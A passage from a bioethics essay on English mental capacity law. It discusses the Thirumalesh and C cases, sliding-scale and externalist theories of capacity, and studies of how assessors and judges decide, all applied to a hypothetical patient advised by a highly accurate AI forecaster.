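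*The Roles of Understanding and Belief in Prognostic Awareness* (2024) notes that patients may not accept a prognosis even after a doctor has conveyed it adequately. An assessor who notes only the disbelief may be unable to tell whether it comes from mistrust or faulty inference. Kramer (2025) describes a man with kidney failure who denied that he needed dialysis even when he had symptoms of fluid overload. Kramer argues that if a patient disbelieves doctors because he has good reason to distrust them, the situation is unjust whether or not he has capacity.

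Assessors can also mistake unusual values for faulty reasoning. According to *Mental Capacity Law, Autonomy, and Best Interests*, English courts sometimes treat a way of reasoning as proof of incapacity, above all when patients with anorexia refuse food and apparently stand by the refusal on reflection. The article objects that judges in these cases impose an outside standard of rationality. Anorexia is a difficult example because the illness may have produced the values the patient endorses. Nobody has suggested that Mara's values have such an origin.

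### Whether consent requires rational beliefs

Some philosophers would ask more of the chooser than the law does. In *Should informed consent be based on rational beliefs?*, Savulescu and Momeyer (1997) argued that consent should be based on rational beliefs as well as on information. Doctors inform patients so that they will hold true beliefs about their situation, and true beliefs help people run their own lives. A patient who reasons badly about the facts will not end up with true beliefs, so doctors should also help patients think more rationally.

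Savulescu and Momeyer presented rational belief as an ideal for consent that doctors should aim at. If it became a test of capacity, it would count heavily against anyone who disbelieved a near-infallible forecast. But one can accept that good consent rests on rational beliefs without thinking that people whose beliefs fall short should lose the right to decide. Savulescu and Momeyer also distinguished rational beliefs from rational choices, and did not require an autonomous choice to be rational. Mara would meet their standard, since she believes the forecast.

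In *Court rules that patients have a right to disbelieve doctors*, Wilkinson, Moore and Wellesley (2024) object to judging capacity by belief at all, because what people value affects what they believe and whom they are able to believe. A patient who badly wants to live may find hope where a doctor finds none, and an assessor who penalises the belief also penalises the wish behind it. Wilkinson and colleagues also distinguish people who cannot believe something, perhaps because of a delusion of persecution, from people who could believe it and choose not to. A vaccine sceptic may reject what every health professional says and still be able to decide about a vaccine.

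The objection about values is the stronger of the two, though it does not make wishful thinking good reasoning. "Cannot" and "chooses not to" are hard to distinguish, because few people can choose what to believe the way they choose what to eat. An assessor might do better to ask whether any evidence would change the person's mind. Someone who can describe such evidence is at least still open to reasons.

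### The case of Sudiksha Thirumalesh

In 2023 an English court had to decide what a patient's disbelief proves. The patient, Sudiksha Thirumalesh, was 19 and had been born with RRM2B, a rare and incurable mitochondrial disease that had damaged her sight, hearing, muscles, kidneys and lungs. She had still attended a mainstream school and was studying for her A levels. The Court of Appeal's *Thirumalesh Chellamal Hemachandran v Sudiksha Thirumalesh (Deceased)* (2024) records that she went into intensive care in Birmingham in August 2022 with pneumonia and Covid, and that doctors could never take her off the ventilator. She needed a feeding tube, and dialysis every other day, but she was fully conscious and could speak through a voice box.

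By October 2022 a leading specialist considered her terminally ill. In March 2023 her doctors recommended palliative care, with limits on her dialysis. She wanted to live long enough to try an experimental nucleoside treatment in North America, and said she wanted to "die trying to live". Wheeler (2024) explains in *Testing mental capacity* that nucleosides appeared to help patients with a similar disease who received them early, but researchers were still some way from a treatment for hers.

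The patient knew her disease was progressive and might eventually kill her. She did not believe she might have only days or weeks left, and she blamed her worsening breathing on the after-effects of Covid. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *When does disbelieving your doctor shade into incapacity?*, she had defied her doctors' expectations before and had survived two life-threatening episodes that July. Her disagreement seems to have combined a mistaken inference about the cause of her worsening breathing, some mistrust based on experience, and an overwhelming desire to survive.

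Two psychiatrists gave evidence. Dr Bagchi reported that the patient had full capacity. Dr Mynors-Wallis first concluded that she lacked it. She had refused to speak to him, so he relied on her age and on research about long stays in intensive care. He changed his mind after he met her and could examine her own thinking instead of judging her by the group she belonged to. He still thought that her disbelief prevented her from weighing the options, but he could find no impairment of her mind or brain. Only the hospital trust maintained that she lacked capacity, arguing that she was delusional.

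Mrs Justice Roberts agreed with the trust. She held that a person who does not believe information cannot use or weigh it, and that this differed from making an unwise decision. She then inferred an impairment from the trauma of a year in intensive care, Sudiksha's fear of dying, and her "fundamentally illogical or irrational refusal to contemplate an alternative". The Official Solicitor, who represented Sudiksha, had argued that it would be circular to use the same beliefs to show both the inability and the impairment that caused it. Roberts replied that she had also relied on evidence of the trauma, but that evidence had not persuaded either psychiatrist of an impairment. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre's *Lethal paternalism* objected that the court had treated a patient's disagreement with her doctors as a sign of impaired capacity.

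Sudiksha died in September 2023 after a cardiac arrest, before any court had decided what treatment was in her best interests. Her parents appealed, and in July 2024 the Court of Appeal set the finding aside. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Belief and mental capacity* reproduces much of the reasoning. Lady Justice King held that the Act does not require belief. Earlier judges had read that requirement into it because a judge in 2007 misread a 1997 case, in which the court had said only that disbelief may indicate incapacity. Sudiksha's beliefs about her prognosis were "relevant, but not determinative". King also held that Roberts had not given sufficient reasons for rejecting the psychiatrists' shared conclusion.

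The court did not decide whether Sudiksha would have passed the functional test if Roberts had applied it correctly. King said this was unnecessary because Roberts had also erred by failing to justify departing from the experts. Once the finding of incapacity was set aside, Sudiksha was presumed to have had capacity all along. King also accepted that when there is an objectively verifiable medical consensus, a patient who does not believe it may be unable to understand or weigh the information. She gave no general rule for recognising such a patient, beyond applying the words of the Act to the facts.

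An assessor with a 99.9% forecast could still argue that anyone who disbelieves such strong evidence must be unable to use it. After the appeal, it would have to show this inability from the person's own thinking and show that an impairment caused it. It could not rely on its forecast having been right. Sudiksha's doctors appear to have been right about how close she was to death, and the Court of Appeal, which knew when she had died, still ruled against the finding that she lacked capacity.

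### Whether an adviser's power to persuade is a reason for mistrust

A vastly better-informed adviser would probably also be very good at changing people's minds, as existing AI systems already are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a partner, and rated it again. The partner was a human persuader, an AI system arguing for the proposal, or, as a control, an AI system chatting about a non-political topic. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

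The AI systems moved opinion 8.2 percentage points further than ordinary members of the public, 5.6 points further than the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. They also beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared in advance. Debaters who then trained against the AI that had beaten them still trailed by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, an AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence and canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

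The AI systems' lead seems to come from the amount of information they supplied. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the systems to the length and speed of human messages, the number of claims fell to about 12, and the systems did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were false.

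These results cast doubt on how much people can learn from finding an argument convincing, though they do not show that a persuasive adviser is dishonest. The researchers had instructed the systems to persuade, and the conversations were between strangers, mostly about public policy. If Mara would feel equally convinced whether or not the treatment was right for her, feeling convinced should not change her view of it. The system's forecasting record would still count, as long as she had learned of it from another source. She therefore has good reason to accept the forecast because of that record, and to be wary of the system's eloquence about what she ought to want.

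The experiments also suggest that it isn't unusual to remain unpersuaded. Among participants who had opposed a proposal at the start, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human. So about half of the opponents who talked to an AI system still didn't support the proposal, even though the AI was more persuasive than any human in the study, and nobody would conclude that they were all unable to reason. Many of those who did change their minds didn't stay persuaded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

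Someone assessing Mara's capacity would therefore have to examine agreement as carefully as refusal. If she had agreed to the treatment after a long conversation, her agreement alone would not show whether she had seen a good reason for it or had only heard more claims than she could answer.

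## Whether the harm in a choice may count against capacity

Sudiksha Thirumalesh's doctors thought that she was dying, and she did not believe them. C, the woman who refused dialysis in London eight years earlier, would probably have recovered with treatment but did not want to. The judge in her case took the strictest position on outcomes, which is that the harm in a choice does not count against the chooser's capacity. Philosophers and lawyers have since proposed several ways to count the harm without making it decisive.

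### The case of C

*Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and V* (MacDonald, 2015) describes a woman of about 50 who had lived for her looks, men, money and what she called a "sparkly" life. Within a year she had breast cancer, a long relationship ended badly, and she lost her business and her home. In September 2015 she went to a beach and took 60 paracetamol tablets with champagne. She survived, but her liver and kidneys were damaged and she needed four hours of dialysis three times a week.

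One specialist estimated an 85% to 95% chance that her kidneys would recover, but less than 20% if they had not recovered within three months. By the hearing on 13 November, more than nine weeks had passed with no sign of recovery. Without dialysis she would probably die within five to ten days. She refused dialysis, and her daughters supported her.

The hospital accepted that C could understand and retain the information and communicate a decision. It argued that she could not use or weigh her good prognosis, because she dismissed it and had closed her mind to a future in which she got better. Two psychiatrists agreed and, with some hesitation, attributed this to a personality disorder. A third thought that she had capacity, but he gave almost no reasons in his report.

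MacDonald found that C's doctors had not been consistently hopeful in what they told her. On 2 November one doctor said that nobody could predict how long her recovery would take or how complete it would be. The next day another told her that she could be out with a drink in her hand by Christmas. Her flat statements that she would never recover were therefore weaker evidence of incapacity than the psychiatrists had supposed. She had also told one psychiatrist that she knew she could get better and did not want to.

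MacDonald's main point of law was that a person who is able to weigh a piece of information may decide to give it no weight. C had weighed her prognosis against the pain and exhaustion of treatment, the risk of lifelong dialysis, and the loss of her looks and her old life. The hospital had to prove that she could not weigh these things, but it proved only that she weighed them unusually. MacDonald was concerned that one psychiatrist had set the standard too high by looking for a balanced and nuanced position. Even if C had failed the test, he would have had difficulty finding that a personality disorder was the cause, since the evidence did not clearly distinguish one from the thinking of a stubborn and self-centred woman.

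The judge called the case finely balanced and dismissed the hospital's application, but the doctors could keep trying to persuade her. C had died by April 2016. The case summary *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and Another* reports that the court considered that month whether to keep protecting her family's anonymity.

Under MacDonald's rule, Mara would be in the same position as C even with a forecast of 99.9%, because the rule concerns who assigns the weights, not how good the information is. In applying it to the facts, however, he could partly excuse C's dismissals of her prognosis because her doctors had been unsure. A patient who said the same things about a system's consistent and nearly infallible forecast would not have that excuse. Mara doesn't need it because she accepts the forecast.

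### Harm as evidence of incompetence

Neil Pickering, Giles Newton-Howes and Greg Young attack this judgment on philosophical grounds in *Harmful Choices, the Case of C, and Decision-Making Competence*. They call MacDonald's position internalism because it makes competence depend only on what happens in the chooser's mind. They defend externalism, the view that an assessor should also judge the outcome of a decision. In some cases, they think, nobody could find a person incompetent without looking at the outcome.

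This has some merit, because people often discover a fault in a process from its results, as a shopkeeper discovers a faulty till when the day's total is absurd. "Weighing" is also hard to observe. When a patient recites her reasons, the assessor has only her word that they influenced her choice.

But externalism can mean either that harm is evidence of incompetence or that harm helps set the level of ability a person needs, which would make it part of what incompetence is. The difference matters once the assessor knows far more than the chooser. Better evidence, such as a close inspection of the person's reasoning, can replace the evidence that harm provides, but no inspection could clear someone whose incompetence consisted partly in the harm.

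A harmful choice is better grounds for suspecting incapacity where incapacity is more common. *Ditching decision-making capacity* (Fogal and Schwan, 2023) cites a meta-analysis that found incapacity in 2.8% of healthy elderly adults and 26% of medical inpatients. Suppose, as before, that 60% of people who lack capacity would make a harmful refusal and 10% of the rest would. A harmful refusal then raises the chance of incapacity to about 15% in the healthy group and 68% among inpatients. It might therefore have been reasonable to suspect that an inpatient like C lacked capacity. But by the time of the hearing, the court had two months of medical notes, three psychiatrists' opinions and her family's account of her character. With so much direct evidence of how she thought, the fact that her choice would be fatal could add little.

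Several commentators doubted in published replies that an assessor could identify the harmful choices. Demaree-Cotton and Earp (2022), in *Against Externalism in Capacity Assessment*, argue that an apparently harmful refusal should not be decisive. A choice can seem harmful without being so, because a person's interests depend largely on their own considered and well-informed values, and because having one's decisions respected is a large part of a good life. On this view, forcing dialysis on C under heavy sedation would have harmed her in a way that a kidney specialist's forecast leaves out. Johal, Finnerty and Parsons (2022), in *"Harmful" Choices and Subjectivity*, also reject externalism and stress how hard it is to say which choices are harmful, and Schantz and Fox add that the leading theories of harm give different answers about C.

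A superior assessor might overcome some of these doubts, at least for people whose values it knew well, but it could not overcome an objection from the philosopher Jennifer Hawkins. In *Affect, Values and Problems Assessing Decision-Making Capacity* (2023), she argues that externalism needs a limit on when harm may count, and a justification for that limit. Pickering and colleagues say that harm should count against a person "in some cases". If nothing determines which cases, an assessor that detects every harmful choice can apply the principle to all of them.

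### The sliding scale

The harm in a choice can also affect how much ability a person needs to make it. On the sliding scale, the standard for capacity rises with the stakes, so a patient choosing between two similar antibiotics needs much less ability than one refusing life-saving treatment. The idea dates from at least 1984, and its best-known defenders are Buchanan and Brock. English judges have used it too. In *Re T*, a 1990s case about refusing treatment, the court said that a more serious decision requires greater capacity.

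Buchanan and Brock argue that the scale strikes the best balance between a patient's welfare and her freedom to decide. An assessor can make two mistakes: leaving an incompetent person to harm herself, or overruling a competent one. The first mistake gets worse as the possible harm grows. They also point out that people already judge competence this way. For example, a family may let a confused grandfather choose his lunch but not sell his house.

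Mark Wicclair, a persistent critic of the scale, thinks it lets the expected result of a choice influence what should be a test of how the patient made it. Assessors who think the risks are great could set the standard too high for anyone to meet, and those who like the patient's choice could set it so low that she would pass in almost any mental state. Wicclair also argues that the scale leaves the rule against overruling competent patients with little force, because "competent" would partly mean "safe to leave in charge". Brock replied that this would be true only if assessors could find a patient incompetent solely because they believed overruling her would be good for her, whereas the scale also requires a shortfall in ability.

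To see how far Brock's reply goes, suppose an assessor could score ability from 0 to 100. Accepting a certain treatment requires a score of 40, and refusing it requires 80.

| Ability | Accepts, sliding scale | Refuses, sliding scale | Refuses, outcome test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Lacks capacity | Lacks capacity | Lacks capacity |
| 60 | Has capacity | Lacks capacity | Lacks capacity |
| 90 | Has capacity | Has capacity | Lacks capacity |

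The sliding scale stops short of an outcome test because the person who scores 90 may refuse, however disastrous the refusal. For the person who scores 60, though, the two tests give the same result, and she has little choice because she has the capacity to say yes but not to say no.

In their systematic review, *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, Noah Berens and Scott Kim found this asymmetry raised as an objection in 11 of 41 publications. Defenders of risk-sensitive assessment disagree about how to answer it. Buchanan and Brock accept that a patient may be competent to consent to a treatment but not to refuse it. Brock adds that consenting and refusing involve different reasoning, so a person may be able to do one properly but not the other. Govert den Hartogh rejects the asymmetry. He thinks a refusal may be a reason to test a patient's competence, but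 if she fails, her consent is no more valid than her refusal. His version seems the best, because it sets one standard for the whole decision, so whether a patient is judged competent doesn't depend on which answer she gives.

A superintelligent assessor's better predictions would not necessarily put the standard for capacity out of reach. Suppose the standard rises with expected harm, meaning the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a human doctor is already 90% sure of Mara's decline, the system's 99.9% raises the expected harm by only 11%. The effect would be larger where doctors had been guessing, but it could lower the standard as well as raise it, since the system would also find that many alarming choices were safe. The main danger is a sliding scale with no upper limit. Unless ordinary adults can meet the highest standard, a grave enough harm will disqualify everyone,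 and the scale will have become an outcome test.

*Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* points out that people have the relevant abilities to different degrees, while doctors and lawyers usually want a yes or a no. Somebody has to draw a line, so critics of the scale, who won't use risk to place it, must say what they would use instead.

Berens and Kim found that 22 of the 41 publications supported a sliding scale, in which the standard itself rises with the risk. Another 12 supported only requiring stronger evidence that the person meets a fixed standard, and seven supported neither idea. The majority carries less weight than its size suggests, because most arguments for the scale appealed to intuition or practical convenience. Much of the disagreement came from different definitions. All 12 publications that settle capacity and the right to decide in a single step supported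 the scale, and none of the seven that treat them as two separate questions did.

Pickering argues that the harm in a choice may reveal incompetence, but still belongs with the critics of the sliding scale, on which riskier choices require a higher standard of competence. *Risk-related standards of competence are a nonsense* (Pickering, 2022) rejects that scale outright. The two positions are consistent because harm can be evidence of incompetence without changing what counts as incompetence.

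### Asking for better evidence instead

The proposal to require clearer evidence of capacity for riskier decisions, but not stricter criteria, deserves more attention than it has had. None of the publications in the review argued against it, and *Against Over-Protectionism* (2022), one of the replies to Pickering and colleagues, defends it.

A little arithmetic shows what this would mean. Let *p* be the probability that the person has capacity, *a* the cost of overruling someone who has it, and *h* the cost of leaving someone who lacks it to suffer the harm. Respecting the decision has the lower expected cost when

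p > h / (a + h)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, *p* has to be above 50%. If leaving an incapable person to the harm is four times as bad as the other mistake, *p* has to be above 80%, and if it is 99 times as bad, *p* has to be above 99%.

In the earlier example, 96.8% of the people whose refusals were harmful and whom the imperfect inspection cleared reasoned soundly. If sound reasoning counts as capacity, they would keep their decisions at the 80% level but lose them at the 99% level, although nearly all of them were able to decide. With the better inspection, which missed only one faulty reasoner in 1,000, they would keep their decisions at both levels. So on this view, a better examiner of reasoning would let more people who make dangerous choices keep their decisions, while a system that was better only at predicting harm would not.

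English law favours the chooser more than this, because the burden of proof stays on whoever denies capacity, even when a life is at stake.

### Hawkins's two conditions

Hawkins thinks harm should count against capacity in a small number of cases. She begins with two patients who have all four of the usual abilities but who, she thinks, should not count as competent.

Terence is a young man who developed anorexia two years ago, improved for a while, and is now dangerously thin. He knows that he is ill and that he may die unless doctors feed him. He would rather die than gain weight. His assessors find that he has capacity because he understands and accepts the facts, and his choice follows from what he cares about most. He dies in his flat several weeks later.

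Donna is an artist in her fifties with diabetes. She became depressed after losing a leg, recovered fully, and has accepted that she must lose the other. While she is in hospital for the operation, her husband tells her that he is leaving her. Afterwards she refuses antibiotics and says that if she gets an infection, she wants it to run its course. She understands what this means and can reason about it, so she too passes the capacity test. She later dies of an infection.

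The usual rules don't let an assessor object to a choice because it is harmful. Value neutrality rules out a finding of incapacity based only on what the patient wants, and diagnostic neutrality rules out one based only on an illness. Hawkins replies that assessors have forgotten why good reasoning matters. She argues that coherent thinking is useful because it helps people reach their goals, and that in medical decisions the default goal is the patient's own good. She therefore defines capacity as the ability to track one's own interests at least as well as most people can. Someone with that ability is still free to act against those interests, for example to spare their family.

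In practice, Hawkins would keep the four abilities as necessary. A person who has them would still lack capacity if, and only if, two conditions were both met:

1. There is good evidence that the person is now making a serious prudential mistake.
2. The person is known to have a condition that is itself known to make such mistakes more likely than usual.

To apply the first condition, assessors would consider whether the person is likely to be happy, whether they are likely to stay involved with the people and projects that matter to them, and whether they are likely to suffer. They would judge this from the person's own point of view over the years to come, and their conclusion may differ from what the person wants today. A choice would meet the condition only if it were irrevocable and far worse than an available alternative. Hawkins would leave the judgement to several specially trained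 people, and if they could not agree, the patient would keep the right to decide.

Terence meets the first condition because he still has a high chance of full recovery, and so of many years he would find good. A patient with long-standing anorexia, little hope of recovery and a poor quality of life might not meet it, and would then count as competent. Donna meets the condition because she has her friends and her art, and has come through depression before.

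Terence meets the second condition because of the rigid outlook that comes with anorexia, provided research confirms that this outlook affects patients' choices. Donna is harder to classify. The psychiatrists Hawkins asked disagreed about whether she had any diagnosis. Hawkins suggests that Donna belongs to a recognisable group of people who, just after shattering news, cannot think or care about their probable future. The argument would be circular if the members of this group had nothing in common except a habit of choosing badly.

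The second condition supplies the limit that Hawkins found missing from externalism, but it should specify how much more likely than normal the mistake must be. Suppose that 5% of ordinary people would make a certain serious mistake and 6% of people with some condition would. The condition makes the mistake more likely, yet five out of six people who had the condition and made the mistake would presumably have made it anyway. The condition would probably explain a person's mistake only if it more than doubled the rate. Hawkins asks only that the rate be higher than normal, which is too little to justify taking away someone's right to decide.

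An assessor might also look for the fault in the patient's values without judging how the patient's life will go. *The ability to value* takes this approach, using the example of a person with an addiction who concludes from their own values that they should not use a drug, then gives in to the impulse. The method suits people who act against their values, but it works less well for Terence, who acts on values that are themselves the problem.

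Hawkins does not apply her proposal to C, but C's decision would probably have stood under it. C's family thought she could never again have a life she would find tolerable, but her doctors disagreed. Her psychiatrists could not agree on which personality disorder she had, and nobody had shown that her disorder made prudential mistakes more common.

For Mara, the AI system might well satisfy the first condition. It could show that decades of mental decline would cut her off from most of what she enjoys, and that she would come to regret refusing. Let us grant that it is right. The second condition still protects her, because she has no known condition of the relevant kind. Disagreeing with a superior adviser does not count as one, and neither does having an ordinary human mind, since Hawkins compares each person with most people. (If most people had enhanced minds, the comparison would give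 a different answer.)

With an assessor this good at detecting prudential mistakes, the result would depend almost entirely on the second condition, and the system could make that easier to meet as well. It might find early changes in Mara's brain that have not yet affected her memory but that, across thousands of patients, make people worse at looking after their interests. Hawkins's test would then count against her, even though she had passed every test of understanding and reasoning. To prevent this, the test would have to require evidence that the brain changes had shaped this particular choice, and that evidence would have to come from her reasoning.

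### How far the law already lets outcomes in

The judgment in C's case, which Mental Capacity Law and Policy describes as the authoritative summary of the law at the time, contains two different statements about outcomes. In one paragraph MacDonald says that the outcome of a decision is not relevant to whether the person has capacity. In the next he says that a fatal outcome is not "of itself" evidence of incapacity. The second statement is narrower, because it only stops outcomes from proving incapacity on their own.

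There is a good legal argument that the first statement goes too far. Even a functional test of capacity involves judgements about what matters, and nobody can fully separate those judgements from the outcome. To check whether a patient understands the foreseeable consequences, an assessor must first decide what they are and which ones are important enough that the patient needs to understand them. On this argument, courts should stop pretending to ignore outcomes and instead let them inform the functional test without dominating it.

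The argument is right about how assessors work, but "manage" covers a wide range of practices. An assessor can safely use the outcome to decide what to ask, since C could not have made a proper decision about dialysis if she had not realised that she would die without it. It is riskier to judge the answers by the outcome, because an assessor who thinks death is the worst result will tend to find that anyone who chooses it cannot have weighed it.

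Under the Act, assessors must therefore disregard whether a decision is wise, yet also judge whether the person has weighed the very things that would make it unwise. *Mental Capacity Law, Autonomy, and Best Interests* traces the effects in the courts, where judges speak of an absolute right to act irrationally but limit it in practice. The article suggests that a court would more readily respect a Jehovah's Witness's consent to a life-saving transfusion than her refusal, whichever she would choose on reflection. It argues instead for a standard based on what the patient would endorse on reflection, in keeping with a society that respects many different values. C would meet that standard if her daughters were right about her, and Mara would meet it on everything we know about her.

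*Wish to die trying to live*, a paper on Sudiksha's case, takes a similar position. It accepts that assessors must inquire into a patient's values and beliefs to some extent, but argues that they should mainly assess how the patient understands and balances information. Otherwise, patients might have to share their doctors' beliefs to keep the right to disagree with them. A court with an AI system as its expert witness could follow this advice by having the system list the consequences Mara has to understand, without letting it determine how much they should matter to her.

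### Giving up the concept of capacity

Daniel Fogal and Ben Schwan think all these repairs are hopeless. They compare two patients, Hansel and Gretel. Both are 40, have a history of moderate paranoia and mania, and have had sepsis from an infected toe. Both refuse to have the toe amputated, partly because paranoia makes them distrust the doctors and partly because they dislike the idea. Their abilities are identical. But Hansel has other illnesses, so another bout of sepsis would almost certainly kill him, while doctors could treat another bout in Gretel.

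Fogal and Schwan think that doctors should overrule Hansel and respect Gretel's refusal. The sliding scale gives this result by classing Hansel as lacking capacity and Gretel as having it. But the usual reason for respecting a capable patient's choice is that it is autonomous, meaning it expresses the patient's own beliefs, values and aims, and Hansel's choice is exactly as autonomous as Gretel's. High stakes can undermine a person's self-control, as with a poker player who compulsively folds whenever the bet is large, but that has not happened to Hansel. He differs from Gretel physically, and the sliding scale wrongly treats this as a mental difference.

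A single standard for everyone would avoid this, but if it were low enough for Gretel to pass, Hansel would pass too and probably die. A standard high enough to stop Hansel would also stop Gretel, who risks only a treatable infection.

Fogal and Schwan's deeper complaint is that the finding of incapacity hides paternalism, which they do not always oppose. Overruling Hansel's autonomous choice is paternalistic, but finding that he lacks capacity makes it look as if he had made no such choice. They would replace capacity with a better measure of autonomy and a separate judgement about who should decide. They propose this as an account of medical ethics and leave aside what the law should be.

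A defender of the sliding scale can answer that Hansel's impaired choice is somewhat autonomous, but not autonomous enough for a decision that could kill him. This is reasonable, but the defender has then conceded most of the point. The danger raises the level of autonomy required, so it is part of the reason for overruling him, and the doctors ought to say so.

The pair of cases is less relevant to Mara than to Hansel, whose abilities are impaired. Still, her case shows a protection that would be lost under the proposal. Under the present law, once she is found able to decide, no forecast of harm, however dreadful, can reopen the question. Under the proposal, assessors would measure her autonomy and then ask separately who should decide. The harm could count at that second stage, where a system that predicts harm better than anyone else would have the most influence.

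## What human assessors do when they are sure a choice is wrong

Busy professionals make most judgements about capacity, and they may be held responsible if something goes wrong. They can't forecast a patient's life as Mara's AI system can, but they are often quite sure that a patient is making a mistake. Their behaviour is the best available evidence on whether the functional test becomes a test of what patients decide in practice.

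### Patients who want to go home

In *Going home?*, Poole, Bond and colleagues (2014) studied how staff on three hospital wards in the north of England decided whether confused older patients could choose where to live. Over nine months in 2008 and 2009, a researcher watched ward rounds and meetings, and the team read medical records and held 92 interviews. They followed 29 patients, who had an average age of 83 and all had some cognitive impairment. Somebody had questioned whether each patient could go home.

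If a patient disagreed with the clinical team, the team was likely to conclude that the patient lacked capacity. Staff judged that 13 of the 29 patients had capacity and 16 did not. Nine of the 13 went home. Of the 16, only one went home, 14 went into care homes, and one died in hospital.

These figures prove little by themselves, because people who cannot decide where to live often cannot manage at home either. The researchers also chose patients to cover a range of situations rather than to represent the wards, and they based their conclusion about disagreement on what they saw and heard, not on a count.

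Poole and colleagues describe a man they call Mr Collier, who was 74 and lived alone in squalor. On a short test of memory and attention he averaged 28 out of 30, the highest score in the study. He put off every offer of carers or sheltered housing, and a social worker concluded he could not understand what was safe. The team decided he lacked capacity and sent him to a care home, although he wanted to go home. At a follow-up interview he said he felt tricked. The memory test does not measure capacity, and he may have had problems it missed. But Poole and colleagues thought worry about the outcome, rather than his mental functioning, had driven the assessment.

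Sometimes a patient's disagreement did come from a real fault. Mrs Carter said that she cooked all her own meals, but on a home visit she could not work out how much water to put in the kettle. Strictly, this tested her housekeeping, since a person who cannot make tea may still be able to decide who should help her. Staff had heard that Mrs Friar's household was "like a madhouse", but after visiting it they changed their minds and accepted that she could decide. In both cases, staff learned far more from the home visit than from the disagreement.

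### Who gets an assessment

A trainee in geriatric medicine admitted to the researchers that staff did not routinely assess the capacity of placid patients, and assessed only those who refused to go along with them. An earlier study of older inpatients, by Mujic and colleagues, had also linked disagreement with the team to findings of incapacity.

Usher and Stapleton (2022), in *Assessing Older Adults' Decision-Making Capacity for Independent Living*, held eight focus groups with 52 occupational therapists in Ireland in 2019. The therapists said that a dispute with relatives or staff typically led to an assessment, while staff generally assumed that a patient who accepted the plan had capacity. They were describing their workplaces from memory, which is weaker evidence than observation, but their account matches what happened on the English wards a decade earlier.

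### What judges rely on

Few of these decisions reach a judge. Ruck Keene, Kane and colleagues (2019), in *Taking capacity seriously?*, reviewed the first ten years of the Court of Protection, the specialist court for such cases in England and Wales. Among about 400 published cases, they found 40 with an explicit dispute over whether someone currently had capacity. Judges decided that the person had capacity in 13 cases and lacked it in 22. In the other five, they decided that the person could make some of the decisions but not others.

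In 23 cases the judge found an incapacity and named the ability that was missing. Judges named "use or weigh" in 21 of them, and in seven it was the only ability named. They named "understand" in 15, but alone in only two. No judge relied on "retain" by itself, and none cited "communicate" at all. Disputes therefore tend to be about "use or weigh", the ability that is hardest to observe and the one where an assessor's opinion of the choice can most easily influence the finding.

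Judges resisted this to some extent. In 20 cases the independent experts agreed with one another and with the professionals caring for the person. Judges rejected the agreed view in four of these cases, each time finding that the person had capacity. In three of the four, the judge had heard directly from the person, which happened in only 13 of the 40 cases overall. One was a young woman with a learning disability and autism. In her case, Mr Justice Cobb thought the answers an expert had taken as signs of incapacity might just as easily show naivety or embarrassment.

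Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the judge who first heard the Thirumalesh case later overrode two psychiatrists in the opposite direction. Published judgments are also unusual. Ruck Keene and colleagues roughly estimate that they make up about 0.34% of the judgments the court might have been expected to produce. High Court judges wrote most of those in the review, which is more attention than someone like Mr Collier usually gets.

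### How much "use or weigh" can cover

Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues (2021), in *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice*, sorted the reasons for finding capacity or incapacity in 131 published judgments into nine kinds. Kim, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Broad concepts and messy realities*, then matched each kind to the part of the legal test it best fits, with one each under "understand", "retain" and "communicate" and six under "use or weigh". An assessor who was sure that Mara was wrong could try to use most of those six to argue that she lacked capacity.

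| Ability under "use or weigh" | What its absence looks like | How an assessor might use it against Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Imagining | Cannot picture an unfamiliar option | She has never lived with serious decline |
| Appreciating | Cannot apply the facts to herself | She lacks "insight" into what she needs |
| Valuing | Cannot care about something relevant | She gives decades of decline too little weight |
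| Thinking it through | Decides on impulse | Difficult, after several long conversations |
| Reasoning | Cannot respond to contrary evidence, or compare pros and cons | She has heard every objection and has not moved |
| Giving coherent reasons | Gives none, or contradicts herself | She wants to stay as she is but accepts a decline that will change her |

None of these arguments shows that there is anything Mara is unable to do. She may keep her view after hearing an objection, for example, and still be able to change it. In 42% of the passages where judges gave a reason, they did not say which part of the legal test it belonged to, which makes their reasoning harder to check. Kim and colleagues recommend that assessors name both the part of the test and the specific ability. Someone else could then ask whether Mara had ignored the evidence or had considered it and disagreed, although an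 assessor could still decide the answer first and choose the reason afterwards.

### Whom the assessor believes

Nobody can watch a person weigh information, so an assessor depends heavily on what the person says. Reed-Berendt and Ganguli-Mitra (2025), in *The relationship between capacity and credibility*, argue that every capacity assessment is therefore also a judgement about whether to believe the person. They discuss Anna, a 46-year-old woman with a mild learning disability and diabetes, who wanted to leave a care home and had written a plan for the support she would need. A psychiatrist concluded that she lacked capacity, citing her rigidity and her refusal to take "reality or other views into account".

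Prejudices about disability, race or gender can make an assessor less likely to believe a person. Philosophers call this a form of epistemic injustice because it wrongs someone as a source of knowledge. The assessor also chooses which decision the person is assessed on. In one case the court asked whether a pregnant woman could decide about an early caesarean, rather than whether she could choose among ways of giving birth, so only information about caesareans counted as relevant.

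The argument is philosophical and uses selected cases, so it cannot show how often prejudice changes a result. Reed-Berendt and Ganguli-Mitra accept that disbelief is sometimes justified, and Anna's plan may have been unworkable, as her psychiatrist thought. Their point about the structure of the assessment, in which one side sets the topic and judges the answers, is better supported.

A better-informed assessor could compare what people say with years of evidence about how they live, so it would depend less on whether they sounded convincing. That would help people who express themselves badly, but the assessor would also give less weight to what people say they want. If it predicted that Mara would be glad of the treatment afterwards, it might treat her statement "I want to stay as I am" as a mistake about herself.

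### The case of ZX

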